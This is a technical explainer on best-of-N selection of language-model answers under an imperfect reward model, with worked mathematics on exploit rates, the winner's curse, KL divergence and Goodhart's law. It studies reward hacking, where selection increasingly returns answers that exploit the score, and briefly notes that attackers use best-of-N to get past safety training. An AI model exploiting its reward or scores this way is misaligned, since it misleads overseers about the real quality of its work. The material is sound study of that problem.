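# Best-of-N selection with an imperfect score: why the winner is increasingly a candidate that exploits the score

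## Choosing the best of N candidates by an imperfect score

Best-of-N selection gets one good item from a source of varying quality by drawing N items, scoring each, and keeping the one with the highest score. A basketball coach who has one place to fill and no time to watch anybody play can measure the N people at the tryout and take the tallest. This is reasonable because tall people tend to be better at basketball, but height correlates imperfectly with skill. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, uses drafting by height alone as its example of this kind of imperfect measure of a goal.

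A *generator* produces items, and each item considered for selection is a *candidate*. A candidate's *true utility* is how good it is by the standard that matters (for the coach, how well a person would play over a season). Usually nobody can measure true utility for every candidate, so the person choosing computes another score, the *proxy*, and selects on that. *Best-of-N* means drawing N independent candidates from the generator and returning the *winner*, the one with the highest proxy score.

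An *exploit* is a candidate with low true utility whose proxy score is high because of a fault in the proxy. The term does not imply intent. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a disorder of the pituitary gland and needed leg braces to walk. He would have won any selection of players by height, but he could hardly have played. The *exploit rate*, p, is the probability that a single draw from the generator is an exploit.

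### Where people use it

Language models suit the procedure because a model's answers to the same prompt vary from run to run. A developer can draw sixteen answers to one question, score each with a *reward model* (a model trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer), and show the user only the top scorer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe two purposes for this. One is alignment, which here means steering a model towards answers that people want and away from answers that break safety rules. The other is to improve accuracy by using more computing time. A model may fail in most attempts at a mathematics problem and succeed in a few, and a good enough score picks out the successes. Attackers also use best-of-N to get past a model's safety training.

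How well best-of-N works depends on the score. A perfect reward model would rank every correct answer above every incorrect one, while a score that is independent of correctness does no better than a random pick, whatever N is, as *Majority of the Bests* (2025) points out. Real reward models fall in between. On one question from the mathematics part of the MMLU-Pro test, the small model Qwen2.5-3B was right in 30% of single draws, and best-of-N with the reward model ArmoRM was right more often. On harder questions, correct answers are rarer and the reward model is less likely to recognise them.

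For programs, the usual proxy is a set of tests. The generator writes many programs for one specification, and the developer keeps one that passes the tests. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a test suite checks only some of the many requirements in a specification.

Developers also choose training data this way. Meta trained its Llama 2 models further on winners of best-of-N, according to Beirami and colleagues. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) trained a model so that a single draw imitates the best of N, which avoids drawing N answers for every question. *RSRCC* (2026), a benchmark of changes in remote-sensing images, used best-of-N ranking to decide which annotations to keep. It justifies this with a formula: if one draw scores above the acceptance threshold with probability $p_\tau$, then at least one of N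 draws does so with probability $1-(1-p_\tau)^N$. For a 5% chance per draw, that gives 40% with ten draws and 99.4% with a hundred. The formula applies to any candidate that scores above the threshold, good or bad, so it supports the method only as far as the score is accurate.

### What selection changes

Selection always returns a candidate that the generator drew, so a candidate with probability zero stays at zero for any N. Changing N affects only how often selection returns each kind of candidate. Training is different in practice, as Wahi explains, because updating a model's parameters can make a behaviour common even if nobody would have found it in any feasible number of draws.

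The change in frequencies has a simple exact form. Replace each candidate's proxy score by its *proxy rank* q, the fraction of the generator's candidates that score below it. A rank of 0.9 means that the candidate beats nine in ten. If no two candidates tie, the rank of a single random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, start from the same step and argue that it costs little generality.) The winner's rank lies below q only if all N draws do. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability $q^N$, and the slope of that function gives the density of the winner's rank:

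$$N q^{N-1}$$

| | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's mean proxy rank | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Chance that the winner comes from the bottom half | 50% | 0.1% | less than 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Chance that it comes from the top 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.997% |
| Chance that it comes from the top 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Chance that it comes from the top 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The winner's mean rank is N/(N+1), which is also the chance that the winner outscores one fresh draw. It rises from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.91 with ten, but the next ninety candidates add only 0.08. Those ninety mostly improve the winner's rank within the top few percent.

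A larger N also disfavours some candidates that a smaller N favoured. At rank 0.9 the density is 3.9 for N = 10, so candidates of that rank win almost four times as often as a single draw would produce them. For N = 100 the density is about 0.003, so they win only about 1/340 as often as a single draw would produce them. The break-even rank, above which candidates gain from selection, is $N^{-1/(N-1)}$, or 0.77 for ten candidates and 0.955 for a hundred. At large N, the winner's worth therefore depends on a small, top-scoring fraction of the generator's output, which the person who chose the proxy may never have looked at.

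Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores. Sessa and colleagues note that any rescaling of the proxy that preserves this order leaves the distribution of winners unchanged. For example, a proxy that equals true utility plus a constant gives every candidate the wrong score but selects the same winner as true utility would. They also conjecture that a training target based on ranks resists exploits better than one based on raw scores. This seems plausible for exploits with absurdly high scores, since the size of the score no longer matters. Using ranks does not help against an exploit that already ranks first, because any margin is enough to win.

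### How far the winners can move from the generator

Best-of-N selection makes a candidate at most N times as likely. A candidate that the generator produces with probability π can win only if it is drawn at least once in N draws, which has probability at most Nπ. Sessa and colleagues derive the exact probability of winning, including for generators that can produce the same candidate more than once. It is the generator's probability multiplied by two factors. The first is the share of candidates that score no higher, raised to the power N−1, which is at most 1. The second corrects for repeated draws and lies between 1 and N. A candidate comes close to the N-fold limit if it is rare and ranks near the top. For example, a top-ranked candidate with probability 0.001 wins 9.5% of the time at N = 100, a 95-fold increase. The lowest-ranked candidate wins only if all N draws produce it.

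The *KL divergence* puts the movement of the whole distribution into one number. For each candidate, take the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a single draw, take the natural logarithm, and average over the winners. The unit is the nat. For the density above, the ratio at rank q is $Nq^{N-1}$ and the average of $\log q$ over winners is −1/N, so the divergence comes to

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

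This is 0 for N = 1, then 1.4 nats for ten candidates, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Several earlier papers, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), had treated it as exact. The counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, the better output nearly always wins, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For long texts the formula is still a good approximation, because the generator hardly ever writes the same text twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to a wider class of generators, including those with continuous outputs.

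The divergence also lets us describe best-of-N in terms of reinforcement learning. A common training objective for language models rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. Best-of-N produces exactly the distribution that is optimal for this objective when the penalty has weight 1/(N−1) and the reward is, for a generator that never repeats itself, the logarithm of the proxy rank. Raising N is therefore equivalent to reducing the penalty's weight.

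A small KL divergence is only weak evidence that the winners are good, though. It grows only with the logarithm of N, and it is an average, so one rare kind of candidate can become many times more common while the divergence stays at a few nats. Gao and colleagues warn that a small but well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods.

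### The winner's curse and a real loss of value

Even if each proxy score is the true utility plus a random error that averages zero, the winner's score is too high on average, because a candidate with a positive error is more likely to win. This is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which an object is worth about the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate wins and tends to overpay. Three petroleum engineers described the effect in 1971, after oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases.

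In a simple case where every candidate has the same true utility and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten scores overstates its candidate's utility by 1.54 on average, and the highest of a hundred by 2.51. The average winning score therefore rises from N = 10 to N = 100 while the winner's true utility stays the same. The only loss is the work of drawing ninety more candidates.

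Now let true utility vary as well, normally and with the same spread as the errors, around an average of 0. With ten candidates, the winner has an average score of 2.18 and an average true utility of 1.09. With a hundred, these rise to 3.55 and 1.77, so the score overstates the winner's utility by more, but the winner is also better. *Embedded Agency* says that Bayesian reasoning seems to deal with this kind of error, and here it does, because somebody who knows the two spreads can halve each score to get an estimate that is right on average. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the highest-scoring candidate was already the right choice.

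True utility falls only if candidates at the very top of the proxy ranking are worse, on average, than those somewhat below them, as can happen when rare exploits outscore everything else. Khalaf and colleagues also call this fall the "winner's curse", which is unfortunate because it is less common than the overstatement, which occurs with almost any noisy score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes a more useful distinction between a *weak* form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and a *strong* form, in which it is harmful. Wahi reports a case that fits the weak form, although it came from revising a prompt rather than from best-of-N. Adopting vocabulary associated with an automated judge's approval raised the rate at which the judge approved a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%,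 but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later and is much broader. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think this broadening may have made the term ambiguous, and they distinguish four mechanisms. In their basic model of selection, the chooser accepts every candidate that scores above a cut-off. Best-of-N behaves much like a cut-off that rises with N.

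- In the *regressional* variant, choosing for a high proxy also chooses for the error in the proxy. For selection this means the winner's curse, and no inexact score escapes it.
- In the *extremal* variant, a high proxy score leads into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A designer may have fitted the proxy to ordinary cases only, or different forces may operate at the extreme, as with Wadlow's height. A large N takes selection into that region, and exploits that exist without anyone's design belong here.
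- The *causal* variant requires an intervention. Somebody raises the proxy by a route that does not raise the goal, as a coach would by handing out high-heeled shoes. Picking among finished candidates cannot cause this, but changing the generator to get better scores can.
- The *adversarial* variant requires another agent with other aims, such as a college player who adds a few centimetres to his listed height because scouts like tall players. For selection it means that the exploit rate can rise once people who supply candidates learn what the proxy is.

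The first two variants matter most for best-of-N from a fixed generator because they require only selection. They make different predictions about *reward over-optimisation*, in which the proxy score keeps rising under optimisation while true utility falls. Gao and colleagues worked out the effect of purely regressional error. If true utility is normally distributed, and the error is independent of it and either normal or confined to a narrow range, then a higher proxy score always predicts higher true utility. The predicted gain in utility is only a fraction of the gain in score, equal to the variance of true utility divided by the combined variance of utility and error. In their experiments, however, where a *gold reward* from a stronger reward model stood in for true utility, the gold reward rose and then fell. They concluded that either the errors must have broken those assumptions or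 another variant of Goodhart's law was at work.

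## A rare exploit that outscores every honest candidate

The simplest model in which a larger N lowers true utility has two kinds of candidate. With probability p, a draw is an exploit, which scores above all other candidates and has true utility u. Every other draw is called *honest*. The proxy ranks honest candidates correctly, so its only errors come from exploits, and a larger N does no harm when p = 0. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is optimal for best-of-N, although such a model can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

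### How often an exploit wins

The winner is honest only if all N draws are honest. Each draw is honest with probability 1−p, and the draws are independent, so an exploit wins with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each candidate independently has probability p of being the exploit, the chance that at least one of N candidates is the exploit is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.01, this is about 10% at N = 10, 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. While N is far below 1/p, the chance is close to pN, so it roughly doubles when N doubles. It reaches about 63% at N = 1/p and 95% at N = 3/p. The same formula was used to justify best-of-N for the RSRCC benchmark, where the rare candidate was a good one.

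Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, derived the formula from a generator with only two outputs, a safe one and a rare unsafe one that scores higher. They also measured a growing share of unsafe winners in language models.

This calculation assumes no learning or intent. The generator produces exploits in 1% of draws whether N is 1 or 500, and it never receives a score. Wahi notes that an optimiser can exploit a scorer's weakness without representing it, by keeping high-scoring outputs, and that best-of-N can do this in a single call, with no memory of earlier ones. If 99% of a system's outputs exploit its score, that alone is not evidence that the generator learned to do so.

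### The value of one more candidate

Let $M_N$ be the expected true utility of the best of N honest candidates. With probability $(1-p)^N$ the draws include no exploit and the winner is worth $M_N$ on average. Otherwise it is worth u. The winner's expected true utility is therefore

$$V_N=(1-p)^N M_N+\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]u$$

Now draw one more candidate. If the first N already include an exploit, the new draw makes no difference, because the winner is worth u either way. If they are all honest, the new candidate is honest with probability 1−p, and the expected best rises from $M_N$ to $M_{N+1}$. With probability p it is an exploit, and it replaces a winner worth $M_N$ with one worth u. Putting these together,

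$$V_{N+1}-V_N=(1-p)^N\left[(1-p)(M_{N+1}-M_N)-p(M_N-u)\right]$$

so expected true utility rises only while

$$(1-p)(M_{N+1}-M_N)>p(M_N-u)$$

The left side is the chance of drawing another honest candidate times the improvement it brings to the honest best. The right side is the chance of drawing an exploit times the value that the exploit would destroy. As N grows, the left side shrinks because a new honest candidate is less likely to beat the best so far, and the right side grows because the honest candidate that an exploit would displace is better. The two sides cross at most once, so expected utility has a single peak, and somebody who knew both sides could stop at the first N where another draw would no longer raise expected utility.

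The rule also holds if the proxy ranks honest candidates only roughly. $M_N$ is then the expected true utility of the top-scoring honest candidate. It grows more slowly with $N$, so the peak usually comes at a smaller $N$. If scores are unrelated to true utility among honest candidates, $M_N$ stays constant, and drawing a second candidate already lowers expected true utility whenever exploits are worse than the honest average.

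Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a version for any proxy whose scores do not tie. Let Q(q) be the average true utility of candidates with proxy rank q. Then

$$V_{N+1}-V_N=\int_0^1 q^N(1-q)\,dQ(q)$$

$q^N$ is the probability that the current winner ranks below q, and 1−q is the probability that the new candidate ranks above q. A new candidate changes the result only by taking first place, and utility then changes by the sum of the rises and falls in Q between the old winner's rank and the new one's. The weight $q^N(1-q)$ is greatest at rank N/(N+1), so at N = 100 the value of another draw depends mostly on the top few percent of scores. In the two-kind model, Q climbs until rank 1−p and then drops to u. Gui and colleagues prove that for any Q that rises to one peak and then falls, stopping at the first draw that brings no gain gives the best N.

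### Where the peak falls

Suppose that the true utility of honest candidates is uniform between 0 and 1 and that exploits are worthless, so u = 0. The expected best of N honest candidates is N/(N+1), which gives

$$V_N=(1-p)^N\,\frac{N}{N+1}$$

The honest best improves by 1/((N+1)(N+2)) with one more draw. Putting this into the rule and multiplying out gives $1-p>pN(N+2)$, which simplifies to

$$N+1<\frac{1}{\sqrt p}$$

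Expected utility therefore peaks near N = 1/√p. (The figures in this example and in the variations on it below are fresh arithmetic from the formulas, not results from a published study.)

| | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 31 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exploits: expected true utility | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.969 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| p = 0.001: chance that an exploit wins | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 39% |
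| p = 0.001: expected true utility | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.939 | 0.896 | 0.605 |
| p = 0.01: chance that an exploit wins | 1% | 9.6% | 27% | 63% | 99% |
| p = 0.01: expected true utility | 0.495 | 0.822 | 0.709 | 0.362 | 0.007 |

For p = 0.01, expected utility is 0.495 at N = 1, peaks at 0.822 at both N = 9 and N = 10, and falls to 0.362 at N = 100. From N = 69 onwards, best-of-N is worse on average than taking one candidate at random. For p = 0.001, the peak is 0.939 at N = 31, so making exploits ten times rarer raises the optimal N only about threefold.

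The square root comes from minimizing the sum of two losses. The winner's utility falls short of 1 by about 1/N because the best honest candidate is imperfect, and by about another pN because an exploit may have won. The sum is smallest where the two losses are equal, at N = 1/√p. Exploits then make up only about √p of winners, roughly one in ten for p = 0.01 and one in thirty for p = 0.001, so utility starts to fall while most winners are still honest and very good.

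The proxy score does not reveal the drop in the winner's true utility. Suppose each honest candidate's score equals its utility and exploits score just above 1. As N increases from 10 to 100, the winner's average score rises from 0.918 to 0.996, while its average true utility falls from 0.822 to 0.362.

The 1/√p rule assumes that honest values are uniformly distributed, so the best candidate soon approaches the upper limit of 1. Normally distributed values have no upper limit, and their expected maximum keeps growing with N, though it never exceeds the mean by more than √(2 log N) standard deviations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical bound in its analysis of best-of-N. Extra draws therefore remain worthwhile up to a larger N. If exploits are worth as much as an average honest candidate, the winner's expected value peaks at N = 14 for p = 0.01 and N = 45 for p = 0.001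 when honest values are uniform, but at N = 23 and about N = 130 when they are normal.

Wahi works out an example with five possible outputs, in which the proxy ranks two worse outputs above the best one. The top-ranked output has probability 0.5% and a true reward of 0.10. The runner-up has probability 3.5% and a true reward of 0.40, while the best output has a true reward of 0.90. As N grows, the expected true reward under best-of-N rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. With Wahi's probabilities, the peak comes at N = 8, and the expected reward at N = 100 is 0.29. Most of the early decline comes from the runner-up, which is seven times as common as the top scorer. If the runner-up were as good as the best output, the peak would move to N = 14.

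### Exploits that are only mildly bad

The damage from a large N depends on u, because the winner's utility approaches u as N grows. For p = 0.01 and honest values uniform between 0 and 1:

| Utility of an exploit | Peak N | Expected utility at the peak | At N = 100 | As N grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 9 or 10 | 0.822 | 0.362 | 0 |
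| −10 | 2 | 0.454 | −5.98 | −10 |

An exploit worth 0.9 is better than nine in ten honest candidates. It might be a correct answer that the reward model overrates for its confident tone. A developer who picks N far too large still loses value, but only 0.05. An exploit worth 0.5 is as good as a random honest candidate, so best-of-N with a huge N wastes computing time on a result about as good as a single draw.

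A negative u represents a harmful exploit, such as an answer that gives dangerous medical advice, which may do more damage than any honest answer does good. At u = −10 the best number of draws is two, and below u = −16 even a second draw lowers expected utility. For uniform honest values, expected utility peaks at about $1/\sqrt{p(1-u)}$ draws, so making exploits rarer and making them less harmful have similar effects on how many draws are worth making.

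### Exploits that some honest candidates outscore

The formula $1-(1-p)^N$ assumes that every exploit outscores every honest candidate. Wachi and colleagues show that if only some exploits do, the formula still gives a lower bound on the chance that an exploit wins, provided that p counts only the exploits that score above the best possible honest candidate. If exploits make up 1% of draws and one in ten of them scores that high, an exploit wins at least 9.5% of the time at N = 100. However rare these high-scoring exploits are, their share of winners approaches 100% as N grows.

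If the best honest candidates outscore every exploit, honest candidates eventually win as N grows, but N may have to be very large. Suppose exploits again make up 1% of draws and are worthless, and one draw in a thousand is an honest candidate good enough to outscore them. Expected utility climbs to 0.82 at N = 10 and then falls to 0.28 around N = 240, because by then the draws usually include an exploit but none of the outstanding honest candidates. It recovers to 0.63 at N = 1,000 and 0.99 at N = 5,000. Few developers would try thousands of draws after seeing that a few hundred gave worse results than ten.

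This curve has two turning points. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that expected true reward under best-of-N has at most one, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. The example meets those conditions, so the theorem must need another condition. The result of Gui and colleagues allows two turning points here, because it says the curve against N can have no more turning points than the curve of true utility against proxy rank, which rises, drops at the exploits and rises again.

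Exploits that score in the middle of the ranking do no harm at large N. If 1% of candidates are exploits and half of the honest candidates outscore them, the chance that an exploit wins falls from 1% at N = 1 to 0.02% at N = 10. An exploit wins only if it outscores the best honest candidate. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) compare the highest scores of correct and incorrect answers in the same way in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They point out that the change from one candidate to two depends on ordinary pairwise comparisons, while the outcome at large N depends on the extremes. In one of the four patterns they describe, accuracy falls and then recovers as N grows. With a pass/fail score, all passing candidates tie, so the share of correct answers among them stays the same at any N, as *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026)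 sets out.

An exploit can also have a low average score and still come to dominate the winners. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of candidates were safe, with a true reward of 0.8, and 1% were unsafe, with a true reward of 0.2. A filter correctly removed the other 60%. The proxy added a normally distributed error to each true reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. Unsafe candidates therefore scored much lower on average, and had a chance of the top score only because their scores varied more. The unsafe share of winners was 2.3% at N = 1 and 99.96% at N = 8,192, while the winners' average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. All safe candidates were equally good, so selection could improve the true reward only by avoiding unsafe ones. The first few extra draws slightly lowered the unsafe share, because an unsafe candidate outscored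 a safe one in only about 28% of pairs, but with more draws the share rose.

### Exploit rates that differ between prompts

A reward model may have a fault that matters for poems and never comes up in arithmetic, so the average exploit rate across prompts is a poor guide to how often an exploit wins. If one prompt in ten has an exploit rate of 10% and the others have none, the average is 1%. At N = 100, an exploit then wins on nearly all of the affected prompts, or about 10% of prompts overall. If every prompt had a rate of 1%, exploits would win 63% of the time. At large N, a fault confined to a few prompts does less damage than one with the same average rate spread across all prompts, because it can't affect the rest.

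It is also harder to see in an average over all prompts. With uniform honest values and worthless exploits, average utility rises steadily from 0.85 at N = 10 to 0.89 at N = 100. On the affected prompts, utility peaks at 0.55 with three draws and is nearly zero with a hundred. A developer who chose N by the average would choose a large one and leave a tenth of users with worthless answers. Wachi and colleagues prove a general result that if exploits end up being selected on a given share of prompts, the average rate of exploited answers settles at no less than that share.

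### A proxy that is accurate on average

Suppose p = 0.001, honest scores exactly equal utility, and exploits score just above 1. The proxy scores 999 in 1,000 candidates correctly, orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly, and has a correlation of 0.994 with true utility. Despite this accuracy, at N = 1,000 an exploit wins 63% of the time, and the winner's expected utility is 0.367, lower than that of one random draw.

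An average over the generator's output counts each exploit in proportion to how often it is generated, but selection can return it up to N times as often. In the two-output example of Wachi and colleagues, the proxy's root-mean-square error shrinks towards zero as p, the probability of the unsafe output, falls. However small p is, drawing a fixed multiple of 1/p candidates still makes the unsafe output the likely winner.

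Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model by its average squared error over the generator's answers, which training usually reduces. They prove that best-of-N can still degrade once N passes a critical value. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) restates their lower bound on the loss compared with the best available answer. In the worst case, this loss grows at least in proportion to the square root of the product of N and the average squared error, until it reaches a ceiling. The square root arises because the error can be concentrated on rare candidates. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and the average squared error is 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01. If all of the error falls on one candidate in a hundred, the proxy can overrate each of those by 0.1, and a hundred draws will probably include one. If it all falls on one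 candidate in ten thousand, the proxy can overrate each by 1.0. The bound describes the worst proxy for each N, so a particular proxy may do much better.

Testing small values of N does not reveal such a fault either. Gui and colleagues compare two cases that differ only in the top-scoring share δ of candidates. At a given N, the winners' expected utilities can differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$ times the full range of utility. For δ = 0.001 and N = 10, that is about 1% of the range. A developer who sees steady improvement as N rises from 1 to 10 has therefore learned almost nothing about N = 1,000. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest N tested.

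The same calculation shows how many candidates a person would have to check by hand to find an exploit. With p = 0.001, a random sample of 300 candidates has a 74% chance of containing no exploit, and a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 3,000. Checking winners is more efficient. At N = 100, nearly a tenth of winners are exploits, so checking 30 winners gives the same 95% chance. Producing those winners still takes 3,000 draws, but a person has to judge only 30 candidates carefully.

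Gui and colleagues found fairly reassuring evidence about how often real reward models have such faults. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than answers in general in only six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing short Python programs. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on N would help nearly as well as their measure of the top scores did. In those data, reward models that failed on the top-scoring answers tended to rank poorly overall, unlike the near-perfect proxy above. But a set of 32 answers has only a 3% chance of containing an exploit that occurs once in a thousand draws, so these results are weak evidence about faults that rare.

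## When more candidates help and when they hurt

In the two-kind model, a large N does harm because exploits fill the very top of the ranking. For proxies in general, the effect of N depends on a single curve. Let m(q) be the mean true utility of candidates at proxy rank q, the same curve that appeared as Q(q) in the formula for one more draw. The winner's rank has density $Nq^{N-1}$, so the winner's expected true utility is the average of m with those weights:

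$$V_N=\int_0^1 m(q)\,Nq^{N-1}\,dq$$

At N = 1 this is the worth of a random draw, and as N grows the weight moves towards rank 1.

If m never decreases, $V_N$ never decreases either, because a candidate that takes first place ranks higher than the old winner and is therefore worth at least as much on average. The proxy can misrank many individual pairs without making m decrease. A constant error doesn't make m decrease either, which is why Wahi argues that imperfection alone does not force any particular curve.

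An error that differs between candidates can make m fall, but even that need not lower $V_N$. Suppose true utility is uniform between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores it exactly, except that it adds 0.5 to every long answer. Half of the answers are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. At rank 0.25, where the worst long answers come in among middling short ones, m drops from 0.50 to 0.25. At rank 0.75, above which only long answers remain, it drops from 0.75 to 0.50. Yet $V_N$ rises with every draw, reaching 0.836 at N = 10 (an accurate proxy would give 0.909) and approaching 1 as N grows. At large N the winner is nearly always the best of the long answers, so the bias wastes about half of the draws and does no other damage. (This example and the other constructed ones below are fresh arithmetic, not published results.)

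As N grows, $V_N$ approaches the value of m at the top rank, provided m is bounded and continuous there. At N = 1,000, the winner comes from the top 1% of candidates 99.996% of the time. A very large N therefore beats a random draw only if the very highest scorers are better than the average candidate.

### Four regimes

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways in which true utility can respond to stronger selection. They call a steady rise "monotonic improvement" and a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking". A fall followed by a rise is "reward grokking", after the term for a neural network that suddenly starts to generalise late in training. The fourth is "immediate decline". A simple curve produces each of them:

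| Regime | m(q) | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | As N grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | $q$ | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Rise, then fall | $q^4-q^{25}$ | 0.162 | 0.429 | 0.162 | 0 |
| Fall, then rise | $1-q^4+q^{25}$ | 0.838 | 0.571 | 0.838 | 1 |
| Immediate decline | $1-q$ | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0 |

The second row is worth working through. The average of $q^a$ over winners is N/(N+a), so

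$$V_N=\frac{N}{N+4}-\frac{N}{N+25}=\frac{21}{N+29+100/N}$$

The sum N + 100/N is smallest at N = 10, where $V_N$ peaks at 21/49, or 0.429. Replacing N with 100/N leaves the formula unchanged, so best-of-100 is worth exactly as much as one random draw, and best-of-50 as much as best-of-2. At N = 1,000 the winner is worth 0.020.

The curve m peaks at rank 0.916, with a utility of 0.592. With ten draws, the winner's mean rank is 0.909, close to that peak, but winners' ranks vary so much that their average utility is only 0.429. Candidates between rank 0.63 and rank 0.991 are better than a random draw, and the collapse at large N comes from the top 0.9% of candidates.

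The effect of adding candidates depends on where m peaks as well as whether it does. The curve $q^{1/4}-q$ also rises and then falls, but it peaks at rank 0.16. The winner of even two draws usually ranks well above that, so expected utility declines from the start, from 0.300 at N = 1 to 0.222 at N = 2. Similarly, m can dip near the bottom of the ranking without causing a dip in $V_N$.

Real reward models have shown several of these patterns. In the public data that Gui and colleagues examined, Eurus-RM-7B, used to pick short Python programs, did best at N = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by N = 32. Three other reward models (Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B) did best at N = 1 on the same task, with losses between 7.6 and 17.1 points. Gui and colleagues distinguish the two patterns because calling both a "downturn" would hide that selection with those three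 models never helped. Khalaf and colleagues saw a fall followed by a rise with some of the reward models they trained.

In a separate experiment by Gui and colleagues, the top of m changed sign. They had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with the reward model Tulu-3 8B. When the reward model received both question and answer, correctness peaked at N = 64, and the small drop afterwards was within the noise. When it received only the answers, correctness peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 points at N = 256. The top-scoring 1% of answers went from 5.4 points better than average to 3.1 points worse. The drop nearly vanished when a masked question replaced the real one, so the loss of the question's content doesn't seem to explain most of it. Gui and colleagues suspect that the changed chat format played a part.

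How common each regime is depends heavily on which proxies are sampled. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the equivalent question for policies optimised against a wrong reward in small simulated environments, such as grids with a goal square. They made proxies by blending the true reward with a randomly drawn one in varying proportions, then gradually increased the optimisation pressure. True reward typically either rose throughout or rose and then fell, and it did the latter in 19.3% of experiments. A different mix of proxies would change that percentage, so it is not an estimate for language models.

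### A theorem that allows only one turning point

Khalaf and colleagues also claim that the four regimes are the only possible ones. They base this on their theorem that expected true reward has at most one turning point if true reward is bounded and non-negative. The theorem also requires that stronger selection shifts the odds between any two ranks towards the higher one, and that the rate at which the logarithm of the winner's density at a given rank changes with N increases with rank. Best-of-N meets both conditions because this rate is 1/N + log q, where q is the rank.

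The earlier example with rare exploits and still rarer outstanding candidates contradicts this theorem, but its curve has jumps. A smooth curve contradicts it too:

$$m(q)=1.08q-1.92q^2+q^3$$

This curve is bounded and never negative. It rises to 0.189 at rank 0.42, dips to 0.145 at rank 0.86 and ends at 0.160. Averaging each power as before gives

$$V_N=\frac{1.08N}{N+1}-\frac{1.92N}{N+2}+\frac{N}{N+3}$$

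| | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100 | As N grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true utility | 0.150 | 0.160 | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.158 | 0.160 |

Expected utility rises to a local peak at N = 2, falls until N = 10, and then rises again. These swings are small, but they were large in the earlier example.

The error is in the appendix proof. It treats N as continuous and writes the slope of expected utility as

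$$\frac{dV_N}{dN}=\int_0^1 m(q)\left(\frac1N+\log q\right)Nq^{N-1}\,dq$$

The bracket is negative below rank $e^{-1/N}$ and positive above it. Since m is never negative, the product of m and the bracket changes sign at most once. The proof then uses Samuel Karlin's theorem that averaging a function over a family of distributions like this one cannot add sign changes. But the theorem, which *Unimodality preservation by ratios of functional series and integral transforms* (2024) restates, requires the function to be the same across the whole family. Here the function changes with N, with its sign change at rank 0.37 for N = 1, 0.905 for N = 10 and 0.990 for N = 100, so the theorem does not apply.

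The argument would also rule out the regime that Khalaf and colleagues set out to explain, in which utility rises and then falls. Karlin's theorem preserves the order of sign changes when their number stays the same. The product of m and the bracket goes from negative to positive, so if the slope of $V_N$ changed sign, it would have to do the same, and utility would fall before it rose.

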